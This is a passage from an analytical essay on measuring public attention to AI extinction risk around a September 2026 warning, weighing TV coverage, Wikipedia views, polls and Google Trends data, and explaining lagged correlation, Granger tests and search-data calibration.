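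A mental health counsellor in Detroit told the *Journal* that she had watched CNN's Anderson Cooper interview Coxon on Tuesday. The post went up at 8:04 that evening in New York, which left CNN less than four hours to air an interview that day. Unless she or the newspaper mistook the day, the interview was probably arranged in advance. Asianet Newsable also reported that Pirate Wires, a technology publication, saw an email in which a communications firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. The news and X were therefore not independent that evening, which limits what the wave can show about which source moves first. Preparing journalists before an announcement is ordinary practice, and the Pirate Wires report does not show that Coxon's warnings were false. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but that the decision to leave was his own.

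Later coverage had new causes. Amodei's essay and Altman's support came on Saturday 12 September. On Monday the 14th Donald Trump called the push for caution a "hoax" in posts on Truth Social. That evening ABC and NBC led their news programmes with AI risk, according to Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026). Bonilla calls AI risk the consensus top story and thinks CBS covered it more fairly.

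Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center to expose what it considers bias in the press. He argues that the media were campaigning on behalf of AI companies that wanted regulation, so he had a motive to overstate the amount of coverage. But a writer on the other side of American politics describes the same evening similarly. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* lists Fox News hosts who ridiculed the warnings that day, including Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Sean Hannity. AI risk therefore probably dominated American television on 14 September.

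Like the sceptical opinion piece in *The Washington Post* in 2025, the Fox segments would add to a count of coverage even though the hosts were mocking the alarm. *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a newsletter whose author watched 20 hours of the channel, reports that Fox was still covering the subject in the week ending 20 September and was defending the AI industry against the experts' warnings.

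Nobody appears to have published a daily count of articles or broadcast minutes for September, so it is unclear whether coverage was heavier around the 9th or the 14th. Bonilla wrote about one evening, and the networks may have led with the subject on other days too. The *Journal* article covers the first week and quotes a Miami church worker who said the subject was "everywhere in the press now". Everyone in the article had some reason to notice the alarm, including a congressman who works on AI legislation, a minister who has written a book on AI and people who run AI safety organisations. But an executive coach it interviewed had spoken to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday and found none who took the threat to humanity seriously.

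### Wikipedia, book sales and a documentary

Some of the best evidence comes from people who looked for more information. The *Journal* reports that views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold that week, to a record for the article. It does not give the number of views or the baseline period.

Even so, the Wikipedia figure is a better indicator than the X total. Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026), an analysis by a maker of mathematical software, argues that Wikipedia's figures are closer to a record of attention than the measures platforms choose to publish, because they are open and specific to a topic and a language. A view of this article also requires someone to open a page on that exact subject, whereas a post on X can appear to someone reading about football. The figures are ordinary counts, so a record in 2026 means more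 views than in spring 2023. A search index could show that only if a single window covered both years.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said his publisher told him the book sold more copies on Wednesday 9 September than it usually does in a week. He didn't give the number of copies. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals that Wednesday and Thursday, including one of $40,000.

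A documentary about the risks of AI had drawn much less notice earlier that year. The Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in March. Reviews were mixed, and Roher told the *Journal* that he "had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact". After Coxon's post, he began to get more calls from friends and family asking how worried they should be.

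The film had not changed between March and September, so something else must have made Roher's friends call. Coxon's post is the obvious candidate, but the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter also came in between, and they may have prepared people to take Coxon seriously. Roher's account is his impression, measured against his hopes for the film. He gives no ticket sales figures, and the film may have caused a small rise in searches in March that he didn't notice.

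Netflix was due to begin streaming the documentary the week after Coxon's post. A rise in searches or Wikipedia views in mid-September could therefore come partly from people who had just watched it, whether or not they had heard of Coxon.

### Opinion is not attention

Politico published a poll of more than 2,000 American adults on 16 September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were almost certain that it could, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. The parties differed modestly: 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw a moderate chance or more.

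The headline overstates these answers. Someone can think there is a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified, and may rarely think about it. The word "now" implies a change, but Landymore gives no earlier result for the same question. People who had held this opinion since 2023 would give the same answer as people who had formed it that week. The poll did not measure attention, because it did not ask how often people thought, read or talked about the danger.

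### Searches for "will AI kill us all"

Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August. The article credits Google Trends for the figure and draws on a report by Nibble, a learning app. Searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026%, and searches for water purification tablets, foraging guides and making stone tools rose by more than 500%.

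A rise of 5,000% multiplies the starting figure by 51. If 200 people searched for the phrase in August, about 10,200 did so in September. If 20,000 did, the September figure was over a million. The same percentage could therefore describe a minor curiosity or a mass event. The article gives no search volumes for either month and does not name the country.

The figure may be a Google Trends label rather than a measurement. Google Trends lists rising queries with the percentage by which each has grown. When a query has grown by more than 5,000%, the tool shows the word "Breakout" instead, which is usually reported as "more than 5,000%". Google's help pages explain that such queries probably had few earlier searches, if any. If the number came from there, it means only that the phrase passed that threshold and that Google had recorded hardly any earlier searches for it.

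Using the 0 to 100 scores instead would introduce rounding error. If September scored 100 and August 2, the true August value could be between 1.5 and 2.5, so searches could have risen anywhere from 40-fold to almost 67-fold. If August scored 1, the range would be about 67-fold to 200-fold. When the August value is this close to zero, a small error in it greatly changes the result.

The wording of the query matters too. Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all", so people looking for his post or news about it might have typed nearly the same words. The query was bound to draw many searches in this wave, just as "AI extinction" was after the extinction statement of 2023. "AI extinction" would be a fairer basis for comparison, but nobody appears to have extended the series from Trippenbach and colleagues into 2026.

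The survival searches are even weaker evidence, because none of the phrases refers to AI and only their timing connects them with Coxon. Nibble's report suggests that they reflect people noticing how much practical knowledge they lack, though Nibble is a teaching company and has an interest in that explanation. A historian who works with the app also mentions nostalgia for simpler ways of life. People had other reasons to think about emergencies that month, including the war in Iran, which Decoding Fox News describes as a worry for voters.

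Google estimates the actual number of searches for a phrase in Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* reports on a study by VIP-Grinders, a commercial website, that used the tool to estimate American searches for 47 phrases about AI. The total was 1.13 million a year. "Superintelligence" accounted for 45,600, or about 125 a day in a country of more than 330 million people. Questions about AI taking over the world drew nearly twice as many searches as "superintelligence", going by the ratios in the article, but only about a third as many as "AI in healthcare".

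These figures contradict one another. California, New York and Texas together have 1,081,200 of the searches, and adding only Wyoming and Vermont takes the sum above the national total. New York and Texas have exactly the same number, although Texas has millions more people, which suggests heavy rounding. The ten states with the most searches per person are the ten with the smallest populations, and rounding up small numbers would also produce that result. The headline finding, that people in Wyoming search most about AI, is probably an artifact of the tool.

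The search volumes give only a rough idea of scale. Even if the true figure for "superintelligence" were ten times higher, it would be about 38,000 searches a month across the United States. People normally search for phrases on this subject so little that the phrases can remain rare even after a very large percentage rise.

### How "super intelligence" changed meaning

That autumn Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Age of Super Intelligence", and told Americans to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On Truth Social he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". According to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, American searches for the new name then roughly tripled at one point before settling down. TechRadar saw no such rise worldwide.

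Before the order, people who typed "super intelligence" into Google were mostly looking for information about machines that surpass humans, and often about the dangers of building them. Bostrom used the word in the title of his 2014 book, and the Future of Life Institute used it in its 2025 call for a ban. After the order, the same search could come from someone curious about Trump's choice of words, a student reading about government policy, or someone who wanted to know about chatbots and had adopted the new name. A rise in the American score therefore no longer means that more people are worried. It may even mean that fewer are, since TechRadar describes the name as an attempt to cast AI in a more positive light.

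A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing searches for "superintelligence" as one word, the spelling used by Bostrom and the institute, with searches for the two-word version in Trump's order. This would work only with search terms, because a topic could combine the old meaning with the new one. A researcher could also compare countries. If the two-word phrase rose in the United States but stayed flat in Britain, the order would be the likely cause, while a rise in both would suggest a real increase in interest.

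The worldwide line includes American searches. If the United States supplied a share f of the world's searches for the phrase, a threefold rise there would by itself multiply the world total by 1 + 2f. With f at 30%, worldwide searches would have risen by 60%, which should be visible on the chart. Either Americans made a small share of these searches, or the chart's scale hid the change, as could have happened to "AI regulation" in the 2025 charts.

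TechRadar also says that searches for "artificial intelligence" fell because of the new name. That is hard to believe if the new name was searched as rarely at first as the Keyword Planner figures suggest, since tripling the searches for a rare phrase would not take many away from a common one. Searches for "artificial intelligence" would also have fallen that autumn if people were losing interest after September. The article's chart can't show which explanation is right.

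The renaming affects news archives as well. TechRadar reports that American government websites have replaced "AI" with "SI". If officials and some outlets adopt the new term, a search that requires "AI" could miss an article about a federal safety rule, and a search for "super intelligence" could return an article about an ordinary government chatbot. A share of coverage calculated for 2026 would then have errors in both its numerator and its denominator, and the errors would be largest in the United States.

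### The week of the peak

The dated evidence from September falls into two calendar weeks. The table uses the same Sunday-to-Saturday weeks as the one for spring 2023.

| Source | Evidence | Date | Week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Over half the views of Coxon's post | 9 September | 6–12 September |
| Book sales | More copies of Soares's book in a day than in a usual week | 9 September | 6–12 September |
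| Wikipedia | Record views of the article on existential risk from AI | Week of Coxon's post | 6–12 September |
| Television | ABC and NBC lead their evening news with AI risk | 14 September | 13–19 September |
| Google searches | "Will AI kill us all" far above August | No day given | Unknown |

The evidence from X, Wikipedia and bookshops points to a peak in the first week, but each source could easily have missed a later one. Coxon's post was old by the second week, Soares mentioned only one day, and the *Journal* published its article before the second week began. If the Wikipedia record was broken again on 14 September, when Trump was calling the warnings a hoax and the networks were leading with them, the *Journal* could not have reported it. Wikipedia publishes daily figures for each of its articles, so anyone can check whether that happened.

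The television evidence points to the second week, but it comes from a single evening, not a count of coverage. The networks may have given the subject just as much time on the 9th.

Later evidence does not settle the question. TechRadar's chart tracks a name for AI, and the Keyword Planner study, which appeared in November, gives annual totals, so neither would show a higher peak in October. Monthly data would make the sources appear to agree, because all these events happened in September. It would also hide the five days between Coxon's post and the evening when two of the three big American networks led their news with AI risk.

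## Which source moves first

With daily or hourly data, researchers can estimate the delay between a post such as Coxon's and the news coverage that follows, usually by shifting one series in time and correlating it with the other. But shared trends, daily routines and long time steps can produce a false lag or hide a real one.

### Correlation at a lag

Let x(t) be the number of news articles on day t and y(t) the number of searches. The correlation at lag k pairs each day's articles with the searches made k days later:

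r(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(y(t + k) − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ (x(t) − x̄)² × Σ (y(t + k) − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the paired values, and Σ sums over every day t for which both values exist. r(k) lies between −1 and 1. A researcher calculates it for a range of lags, for example from −7 to 7 days, and looks for the highest value. If the highest value is at k = 2, searches tend to follow articles by two days, and if it is at k = −2, they tend to come two days before.

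Suppose an archive usually collects 10 articles on AI risk a day, and people search for the topic 2,000 times a day. The record covers five weeks, and a warning comes out on Tuesday of the third week. All the numbers are invented.

| Day of the third week | Articles | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 10 | 2,000 |
| Monday | 10 | 2,000 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 2,000 |
| Wednesday | 40 | 4,000 |
| Thursday | 20 | 7,000 |
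| Friday | 10 | 5,000 |
| Saturday | 10 | 3,000 |

Articles peak on Tuesday and searches on Thursday. Over the five weeks, the correlation is 0.24 at lag 0, 0.74 at lag 1, 0.94 at lag 2 and 0.44 at lag 3, so the method recovers the two-day delay.

Adding up the data by week removes the evidence of which source moved first. The archive collects 70 articles in each quiet week and 160 in the third week, when searches rise from 14,000 to 25,000 before falling back. The two weekly series have a correlation of exactly 1 at lag 0 and −0.33 at a lag of one week in either direction. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that news and searches moved at the same time.

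Weekly data can also make a lag look longer than it is. If the same warning had come out on Friday, articles would have peaked that day and searches on Sunday, which belongs to the next week. The weekly totals for the third and fourth weeks would then be 150 and 80 articles, but 16,000 and 23,000 searches, so a two-day delay would look like a week's delay.

Monthly data can make a lag of a few days look like a lag of a month. If articles about the extinction statement had peaked on 30 May 2023 and searches two days later, the news peak would fall in May and the search peak in June.

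### Trends and daily routines

Two series that both rise will correlate at every lag, even if they are unrelated. For example, if x(t) = 10 + 2t and y(t) = 5 + 3t, shifting y by k days gives 5 + 3k + 3t, which is still a straight rising line, so the correlation r(k) is 1 for every k. Real series are less regular but have the same problem. Ryazanov and colleagues found a steep rise in coverage of AI after ChatGPT's launch, and almost any other rising series would correlate strongly with it at lags of both −30 and 30 days. Noise in the data would then determine which lag had the highest correlation.

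The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the day before, x(t) − x(t − 1). In the example, the differences are 2 every day for one series and 3 every day for the other, which leaves no variation to correlate. In real data, differencing keeps sudden jumps, such as the one in posts about danger on 28 March 2023, but removes most of a wave that builds slowly over months.

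A second problem is that two series can correlate at several lags by chance because each has its own patterns. For example, today's article count resembles yesterday's, and newsrooms publish less at weekends. To account for these patterns, a researcher can fit a separate model to each series that predicts each day's value from the previous days and the day of the week, then correlate the prediction errors.

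Brookhouse, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Road to the White House*, ran into this problem when they compared news articles with tweets about candidates in the 2020 American presidential primaries. For Donald Trump, the correlation was high when neither series was shifted in time and when one was shifted by any multiple of 24 hours. He was in the news and on Twitter constantly, so the strongest pattern in both series was a daily cycle, which lined up again after any shift of a whole number of days. *Hoaxy* (2016), which describes a system for tracking false stories on Twitter, removes the cycle by replacing each value with the average over the 24 hours around it.

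### What a Granger test adds

The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks whether the past of one series helps to predict another better than that other series' own past does. The researcher fits a regression such as

y(t) = a + b₁y(t − 1) + … + bₚy(t − p) + c₁x(t − 1) + … + cₚx(t − p) + e(t)

where p is the number of past days included and e(t) is the error. If leaving out all the x terms makes the predictions significantly worse, x is said to "Granger-cause" y. Searches that stay high for a week after every burst will largely predict themselves, so the test gives news no credit for that persistence. A plain lagged correlation does.

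Despite its name, the Granger causality test establishes only order in time. If a campaign group regularly emailed journalists in the morning and asked its supporters to post that evening, articles would Granger-cause posts, even though the group caused both. Economists accept this limit. *The Ebola contagion and forecasting virus*, which applies the test to deaths in four African countries, notes that they call the result "predictive causality". The test can also be positive in both directions at once.

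Which source appears to move first also depends on the time step. *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (Towers et al., 2015) warns that the test cannot detect an effect if the delay is too short relative to the interval between data points. If people search within an hour of seeing a story, daily data will show both on the same day, and yesterday's news will add little to the prediction of today's searches.

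### News and searches

Towers and colleagues studied the Ebola scare in the United States in autumn 2014, during the same months as the first wave of attention to AI risk. By the end of October the country had only four laboratory-confirmed cases, so practically none of the searches came from people with the disease. They counted the Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC put out each day for six weeks, and compared them with Google searches and about 250,000 tweets from accounts not belonging to news organisations. They then ran Granger tests with a lag of one day. The table gives the p-values. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a result this strong.

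| Series compared with TV news | News before the series | The series before news |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with "Ebola" | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Tweets with "Ebola" and "symptoms" | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Searches for "Ebola" | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Searches for "Ebola symptoms" | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Searches for "Do I have Ebola" | 0.09 | 0.65 |

News helped predict the next day's searches or tweets in three of the five cases at the usual 5% threshold, and neither searches nor tweets ever helped predict news. The record covers only six weeks, so the lack of a reverse effect is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Towers and colleagues also fitted a model in which news videos "infect" viewers with interest. In that model, people searched for "Ebola" an average of 0.7 days after seeing a video and for "Do I have Ebola" after 3.8 days, though the second estimate is very rough (1.4 to 14.3 days). Tweets followed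 within a day. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, cites another study of the same outbreak in which both tweets and searches peaked within 24 hours of major news events.

The delay was just as short in a study of the false rumour that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim. Brian Weeks and Brian Southwell tracked television networks, more than 25 newspapers and Google searches from June 2008 to election day. According to Ohio State University's *Television Drove Viewers To The Web To Explore Obama-Muslim Rumors* (2010), searches rose on the days when television covered the rumour, fell the next day, and were no longer associated with the coverage by the fourth day. The researchers found no sign that searches drove the coverage, but they looked only at coverage a week later, so they would have missed producers responding to a surge of interest the next day.

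Newspaper coverage did not strongly predict searches. Weeks suggests that newspaper articles settled the question, while cable television showed commentators arguing over it and left viewers wanting to know more. If he is right, the result for AI risk could depend on which news indicator is used, because television guests argue about AI risk without settling anything. Most of the news data on AI risk comes from newspapers and websites, and television transcripts might show a clearer link with searches.

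The largest comparison points the other way. Kwak and colleagues studied how the media and the public in 193 countries follow other countries, and also tested whether news or searches came first. They used daily figures for 37,056 pairs of countries over 404 days, made the series stationary (free of trends) by differencing and similar methods, and ran Granger tests with lags from 1 to 14 days.

| Result of the tests | Pairs of countries | Share |
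|---|---|---|
| Only news helped to predict searches | 2,594 | 7% |
| Only searches helped to predict news | 5,817 | 16% |
| Each helped to predict the other | 6,698 | 18% |
| Neither helped | 21,947 | 59% |

Among pairs linked in only one direction, searches moved first more than twice as often as news. Some of these results must be due to chance, because a pair counted as linked if any of the 14 lags passed the 5% threshold. If the 14 tests were independent, a pair with no connection would pass in a given direction about half the time. The tests overlap heavily, so the false positive rate is lower than that, but it is certainly above 5%.

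Coincidences should favour neither direction, so they don't explain why searches led. One possible reason is that Kwak and colleagues collected only each country's 100 most popular news topics a day, so they may have missed light early coverage of a foreign country. Another is that people look up places before events they know are coming. Sport and travel had the most links in both directions, and a supporter might search for the next opponent's country days before the match reports appear. Technology was one of the 11 topics considered but was not in the top five. A surprise warning about AI is more like an Ebola case than a football match, so the Ebola result is probably the better guide.

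### News and Twitter

Twitter and the press influence each other within hours. Brookhouse and colleagues collected articles and tweets from November 2019 to May 2020 and sorted them into five-minute intervals. They shifted one series against the other by up to 48 hours, in one-hour steps, and repeated this for every two-week stretch of the campaign.

The order varied by candidate. For Andrew Yang, Twitter tended to come first, most clearly in February, when he left the race and many people tweeted about it before the press had written much. For Elizabeth Warren, news led slightly. Granger tests with lags of up to 24 hours gave significant results in both directions, with a stronger effect from news to Twitter. Both effects had mostly faded after about five hours.

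The finding that the delay is short is more secure than the comparison between the two directions. Brookhouse and colleagues smoothed both series so that each article or tweet faded gradually, and articles faded more slowly because they were much rarer. Smoothing makes a series easier to predict from its own past, which leaves less for the other series to add. The slower fading of articles may partly explain why tweets seemed to matter less to the news than the news did to tweets.

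Google searches correlated only weakly with news and tweets. Averaged over the 11 candidates, the same-day correlation with searches was 0.26 for both news and tweets, while the correlation between news and tweets was 0.66. (The paper reports 0.74 for news and tweets, which is the median.) A lag is hard to measure between series that barely move together, so in this setting it would have been much harder to tell whether news or searches moved first than whether news or tweets did.

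Social media led by longer, a full day, in the #StopAsianHate movement, which began there. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025) compares daily tweets using the hashtag with news coverage. American news correlated most strongly with the previous day's English-language tweets (0.71), and Asian news with the previous day's tweets in other languages (0.47). The paper calls this surprising because online movements more often react to the press. It reports the result as a lag of −1, and in *Hoaxy* a negative lag means that false stories came before fact-checks. Readers need to know which series a paper shifted to interpret the sign.

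A more direct method is to follow individual posts. *Which tweets 'deserve' to be included in news stories?* (2022) examines articles from 2,089 outlets that embedded tweets, and finds a median delay of about six hours between the tweet and the article. Because an article can't embed a tweet that doesn't exist yet, the order is clear without statistics, but the method can only show social media moving first. It also leaves out every story that journalists found for themselves.

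### Attention to AI from 2017 to 2019

The closest study on AI itself is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024). It uses 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. The data fall between the waves and cover AI in general, so they can't be used to date any rise in attention to catastrophe. However, the study does look for an order in weekly data.

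Schiff counted tweets by week because members of Congress tweeted about AI too rarely for daily counts and because people tended to tweet on particular days. After differencing, he found that Congress tweeted 22.4% more than usual in weeks when public tweets were one standard deviation above their usual level. When he tried lags of one, two or three weeks on their own, the effects were smaller and not significant. If one group moved first, it did so within the week, and his weekly data cannot show which.

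Schiff nevertheless concludes that the public led Congress, partly because the effect looks one-sided, with an equivalent rise in Congress's tweets associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. But a gap like that can arise even if neither group leads the other. In a simple regression, a rise of one standard deviation in either series goes with the same number of standard deviations in the other. Congress posted about seven tweets on AI in a typical week, so a few more were a large percentage increase, while the public posted over 31,000 and varied proportionally less. Schiff's models are more complex, but the two effects have almost the same p-value (0.003 and 0.002), as we would expect if this explanation were right.

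A second method, which uses earlier weeks of all three series together, attributed 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's tweets to the public. This kind of analysis usually credits movement within the same week to whichever series the researcher places first, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem either.

The most relevant result here is that press coverage and public tweets were hardly linked. More articles in *The New York Times* went with 0.1% fewer public tweets that week, and more tweets went with 0.9% more articles, but neither figure differs meaningfully from zero. The links were also insignificant for messages about ethics, a category whose keywords include "threat", "fear" and "harm". In ordinary weeks, the newspaper and the users of #AI seem to have followed separate interests. They might still respond together to a dramatic warning, but those three years contained none on the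 scale of those in 2023 or 2026.

More recent work on AI still uses coarse data. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tested whether AI patents predict American searches for 20 AI terms and whether the searches predict patents. Their search data run from 2014 to 2023 and cover two waves, but they are monthly, so they could show interest building over a season but not a lag of days.

### The order in each wave

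In these studies, the delays between news, searches and tweets ranged from a few hours to about a day. If attention to AI risk behaves similarly, daily data will show most sources moving on the same date, and only hourly data could show their order. The order to expect also depends on how the story first got out.

| Event | How the story got out | Order to expect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
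| Musk's "nukes" tweet, August 2014 | A post | Posts, then articles | Daily |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A leak on social media | Posts, then articles within hours | Hourly |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A release that the press covered at once | All together | Daily, to confirm the tie |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Press reports of a court case | Articles, then searches within hours | Hourly |
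| Coxon's post, September 2026 | A post, with a newspaper interview ready | Posts and articles together, then searches | Hourly |

News, search and social media should show attention to the extinction statement rising at the same time. *The New York Times* covered it on the day it came out, which suggests that reporters had seen it in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. When an embargo ends, articles, posts and searches all start at once. Scheduled events have the same effect. *Rising tides or rising stars?* (Lin, Keegan and colleagues, 2013) tracked about 200,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2012 American election and found that their tweets peaked in the first hour of each presidential debate. Such a tie would be real agreement on timing, but it would not show whether one source influences another, since all of them would be reacting to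 the same scheduled moment.

Musk's tweet of 3 August 2014 is the best chance to see social media lead by a whole day. But that was a Sunday, when newsrooms have fewer staff, so a delay until Monday might only reflect the working week. A researcher would need to compare the delay with how quickly the press picked up other weekend tweets. Search scores from that summer are probably too low to use, so this event could show only whether posts or articles came first.

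The known dates for the pause letter are consistent with social media moving before the press, but they can't establish it. Tweets about danger jumped on 28 March, and the first press reports came on 28 or 29 March.

Coxon's post has the most exact starting time, but a difference in time zones could still make news appear to lead searches. An archive that uses New York time would date *The Wall Street Journal*'s article 8 September, while Google's longer charts use universal time and would put every search that followed the post on the 9th. Daily data would then show news a day ahead even if people had searched within seconds. Converting everything to one time zone removes that error, but the *Journal* interview took place before the post, so even an accurate order of post and article would mostly reflect what Coxon and the newspaper had planned.

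The 2025 wave is the least promising for finding which source moves first, because the published search scores are weekly and nobody has published a count of posts. News would also almost certainly come first for the Raine lawsuit, since most people could learn of a court filing only from the news.

Even with perfect hourly data, each event provides only one observation of which source moved first. The Obama and Ebola studies could use repeated surges of coverage over weeks or months. For AI risk, a researcher could pool about ten dated events from 2023 and 2026, including Hinton's departure from Google and Amodei's essay, and count how often posts rose before articles. If neither source tended to lead, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that one of them came first in at least eight of the ten events. To claim a general order, the researcher would need the same source to lead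 in nine or ten of them, or would need many more events.

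## Whether the sources agree on the height of the peaks

Comparing the heights of two peaks requires a common scale, and choosing one involves several decisions, any of which can change which peak ranks higher. The scale doesn't affect a peak's date. If Google doubled every score for a query, the busiest day would stay the same.

### Baselines and time steps

The height of a peak can be measured by subtracting the baseline or dividing by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper's monthly articles on AI catastrophe rose from 1 to 10 in an early wave and from 50 to 300 in a later one. The later wave is higher by subtraction, with 250 added articles against 9, but the early wave is higher by division, since it grew tenfold and the later one sixfold. Subtracting is a better measure of height because dividing favours any wave that began near zero, as with the claim that searches for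 "will AI kill us all?" rose by 5,000% in September 2026.

The height of a peak also depends on the time step. Suppose a newspaper publishes 310 articles on the day of one warning and 10 on each of the other 30 days of the month. After another warning, it publishes 40 a day for a month. The first wave is far higher in daily data, at 310 against 40, but lower in monthly averages, at about 20 against 40. Google Trends gives monthly scores for long windows, so those scores would understate a sudden burst like the one that followed Coxon's post.

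### Putting search peaks on one scale

Search peaks taken from different Google Trends time windows are on different scales. In a made-up example, a query accounts for 3 of every 10 million searches in its peak month of 2015, 15 in its peak month of 2018 and 100 in its peak month of 2023.

| Window | Score of 2015 peak | Score of 2018 peak | Score of 2023 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | 100 | – | – |
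| 2014 to 2018 | 20 | 100 | – |
| 2018 to 2023 | – | 15 | 100 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 3 | 15 | 100 |

The 2015 peak in Google Trends falls from 100 to 3 when the period includes 2023. A guide for health researchers, *Google Trends in Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, lists the choice of period among the most common mistakes in using the tool. It recommends downloading one dataset for the whole period instead of joining separate ones.

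A single long window ranks the peaks correctly by height, but Google rounds its scores to whole numbers. The 2015 peak's score of 3 could stand for anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so the 2023 peak could be between 29 and 40 times as high.

Overlapping windows give a more precise answer. The 2018 peak appears in both the second and third windows, so the 2015 and 2023 peaks can each be compared with it. The 2015 peak was 20% as high as the 2018 peak, which was 15% as high as the 2023 peak, so the 2015 peak was about 3% as high as the 2023 peak. After allowing for rounding in both scores, the 2023 peak must be between 31 and 35 times as high as the 2015 peak. This method works only if the query had a peak of intermediate size. Google also updates its random sample of searches once a day, so researchers should download each window on several days and average the results.

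Different queries can be compared on one scale if they appear in the same chart as a reference query. Stewart used familiar subjects as references in a February 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For most of the previous decade, people around the world had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Then AI searches roughly tripled in less than a year and matched searches for birds. Searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years to an all-time high, but were still only about as common as searches for colonising the moon.

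Stewart's chart of alignment searches covers ten years, so the all-time high in February 2023, weeks before the pause letter, was above the 2015 level. But few people who heard Musk's warnings in 2014 would have known the word "alignment", and Stewart read the charts by eye.

The reference query's search volume also has to be steady. Americans searched for ChatGPT about a third as often as for the word game Wordle, but searches for Wordle had fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level. Searches for ChatGPT were therefore only about a ninth of that earlier level.

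### The g-tab calibration tool

A reference query doesn't help if people search for it far more often than for the query of interest. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) shows this with Bavarian towns. Searches for Munich were about 2% as common as searches for "facebook", and those for the small town of Arnstorf about 0.003%. In a chart of both towns, Munich peaks at 100 and Arnstorf at about 0.15, which Google rounds to 0.

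West's tool, g-tab, links such queries through others of intermediate popularity:

1. Choose a set of "anchor" queries that range from very rare to very common. West used about 100 foods and a few common website names, including "facebook".
2. Request them from Google in overlapping groups of five, so that each appears alongside others of similar popularity.
3. For each pair in the same request, divide one peak score by the other. Drop the pair if either peak is below 10, because the rounding error would be too large.
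4. Multiply these ratios along a chain of pairs to express every anchor as a fraction of "facebook".
5. To measure a new query, compare it with the anchor in the middle of the list. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, move to a rarer or more common anchor and try again.
6. Multiply the new query's ratio to that anchor by the anchor's own ratio to "facebook".

A new query takes about two requests on average. West finds that the anchors work best when each is about 37% as popular as the next. If each anchor is r times as popular as the next, the rounding error at each step is proportional to 1/r, and the number of steps needed to cover a given range is proportional to 1/ln(1/r). The total error is smallest when r × ln(1/r) is largest, which happens at r = 1/e, or about 0.37.

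A researcher should calibrate all the waves of AI risk searches in one window, because each g-tab result is a fraction of the highest level that "facebook" reached in the chosen period. If searches for Facebook halved from one window to the next, an AI risk query with a constant number of searches would appear to have doubled. The choice of query still matters after calibration. Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, applied g-tab to AI search terms from 2013 onwards and found that vague terms picked up searches with other meanings.

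Researchers could compare the later waves more simply with a data interface that Google (2025) announced in July 2025. It keeps the same scale from one request to the next, but covers only the last 1,800 days. In October 2026 it reaches back to November 2021, which is far enough to rank the waves of 2023, 2025 and 2026, but not the warnings of 2014 and 2015. Spring 2023 will begin to drop out of range in early 2028. Google still limits access to approved testers.

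### A break in the search data in 2022

A common scale doesn't correct for changes in how Google collects the data. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) documents one such change in Google Health Trends, a restricted service for researchers. In July 2022 Google began using a larger sample of searches and recalculated its figures back to 1 January that year. Myburgh compared weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded in June, with a second download made after the change. The median correlation between the old and new figures was about 0.96 for 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 for 2022. Where the two versions differed by an unusual amount in 2022, the new figure was higher 76% of the time.

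Some of the drop in correlation may come from the small amount of 2022 data, since Myburgh had only about 20 weeks of it. He also tested the restricted service, not the public Google Trends website. If the website changed in the same way, 2015 falls before the change and 2023 after it, so part of the difference between their peaks is artificial. A doubling could not reverse a 33-fold difference like the invented one above, but it would make the ratio unreliable. Dividing by a reference query would only partly fix this, because most figures rose but some fell.

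Surveys avoid these problems, because a share of adults is on the same scale in every year. Rafe and Das compared their index of AI searches with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it is based on only three survey dates. Over three dates, two unrelated series would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about three times in five. The question is also about AI in general, so the answers can't be used to rank the waves of attention to catastrophe.

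### Counts and shares of news coverage

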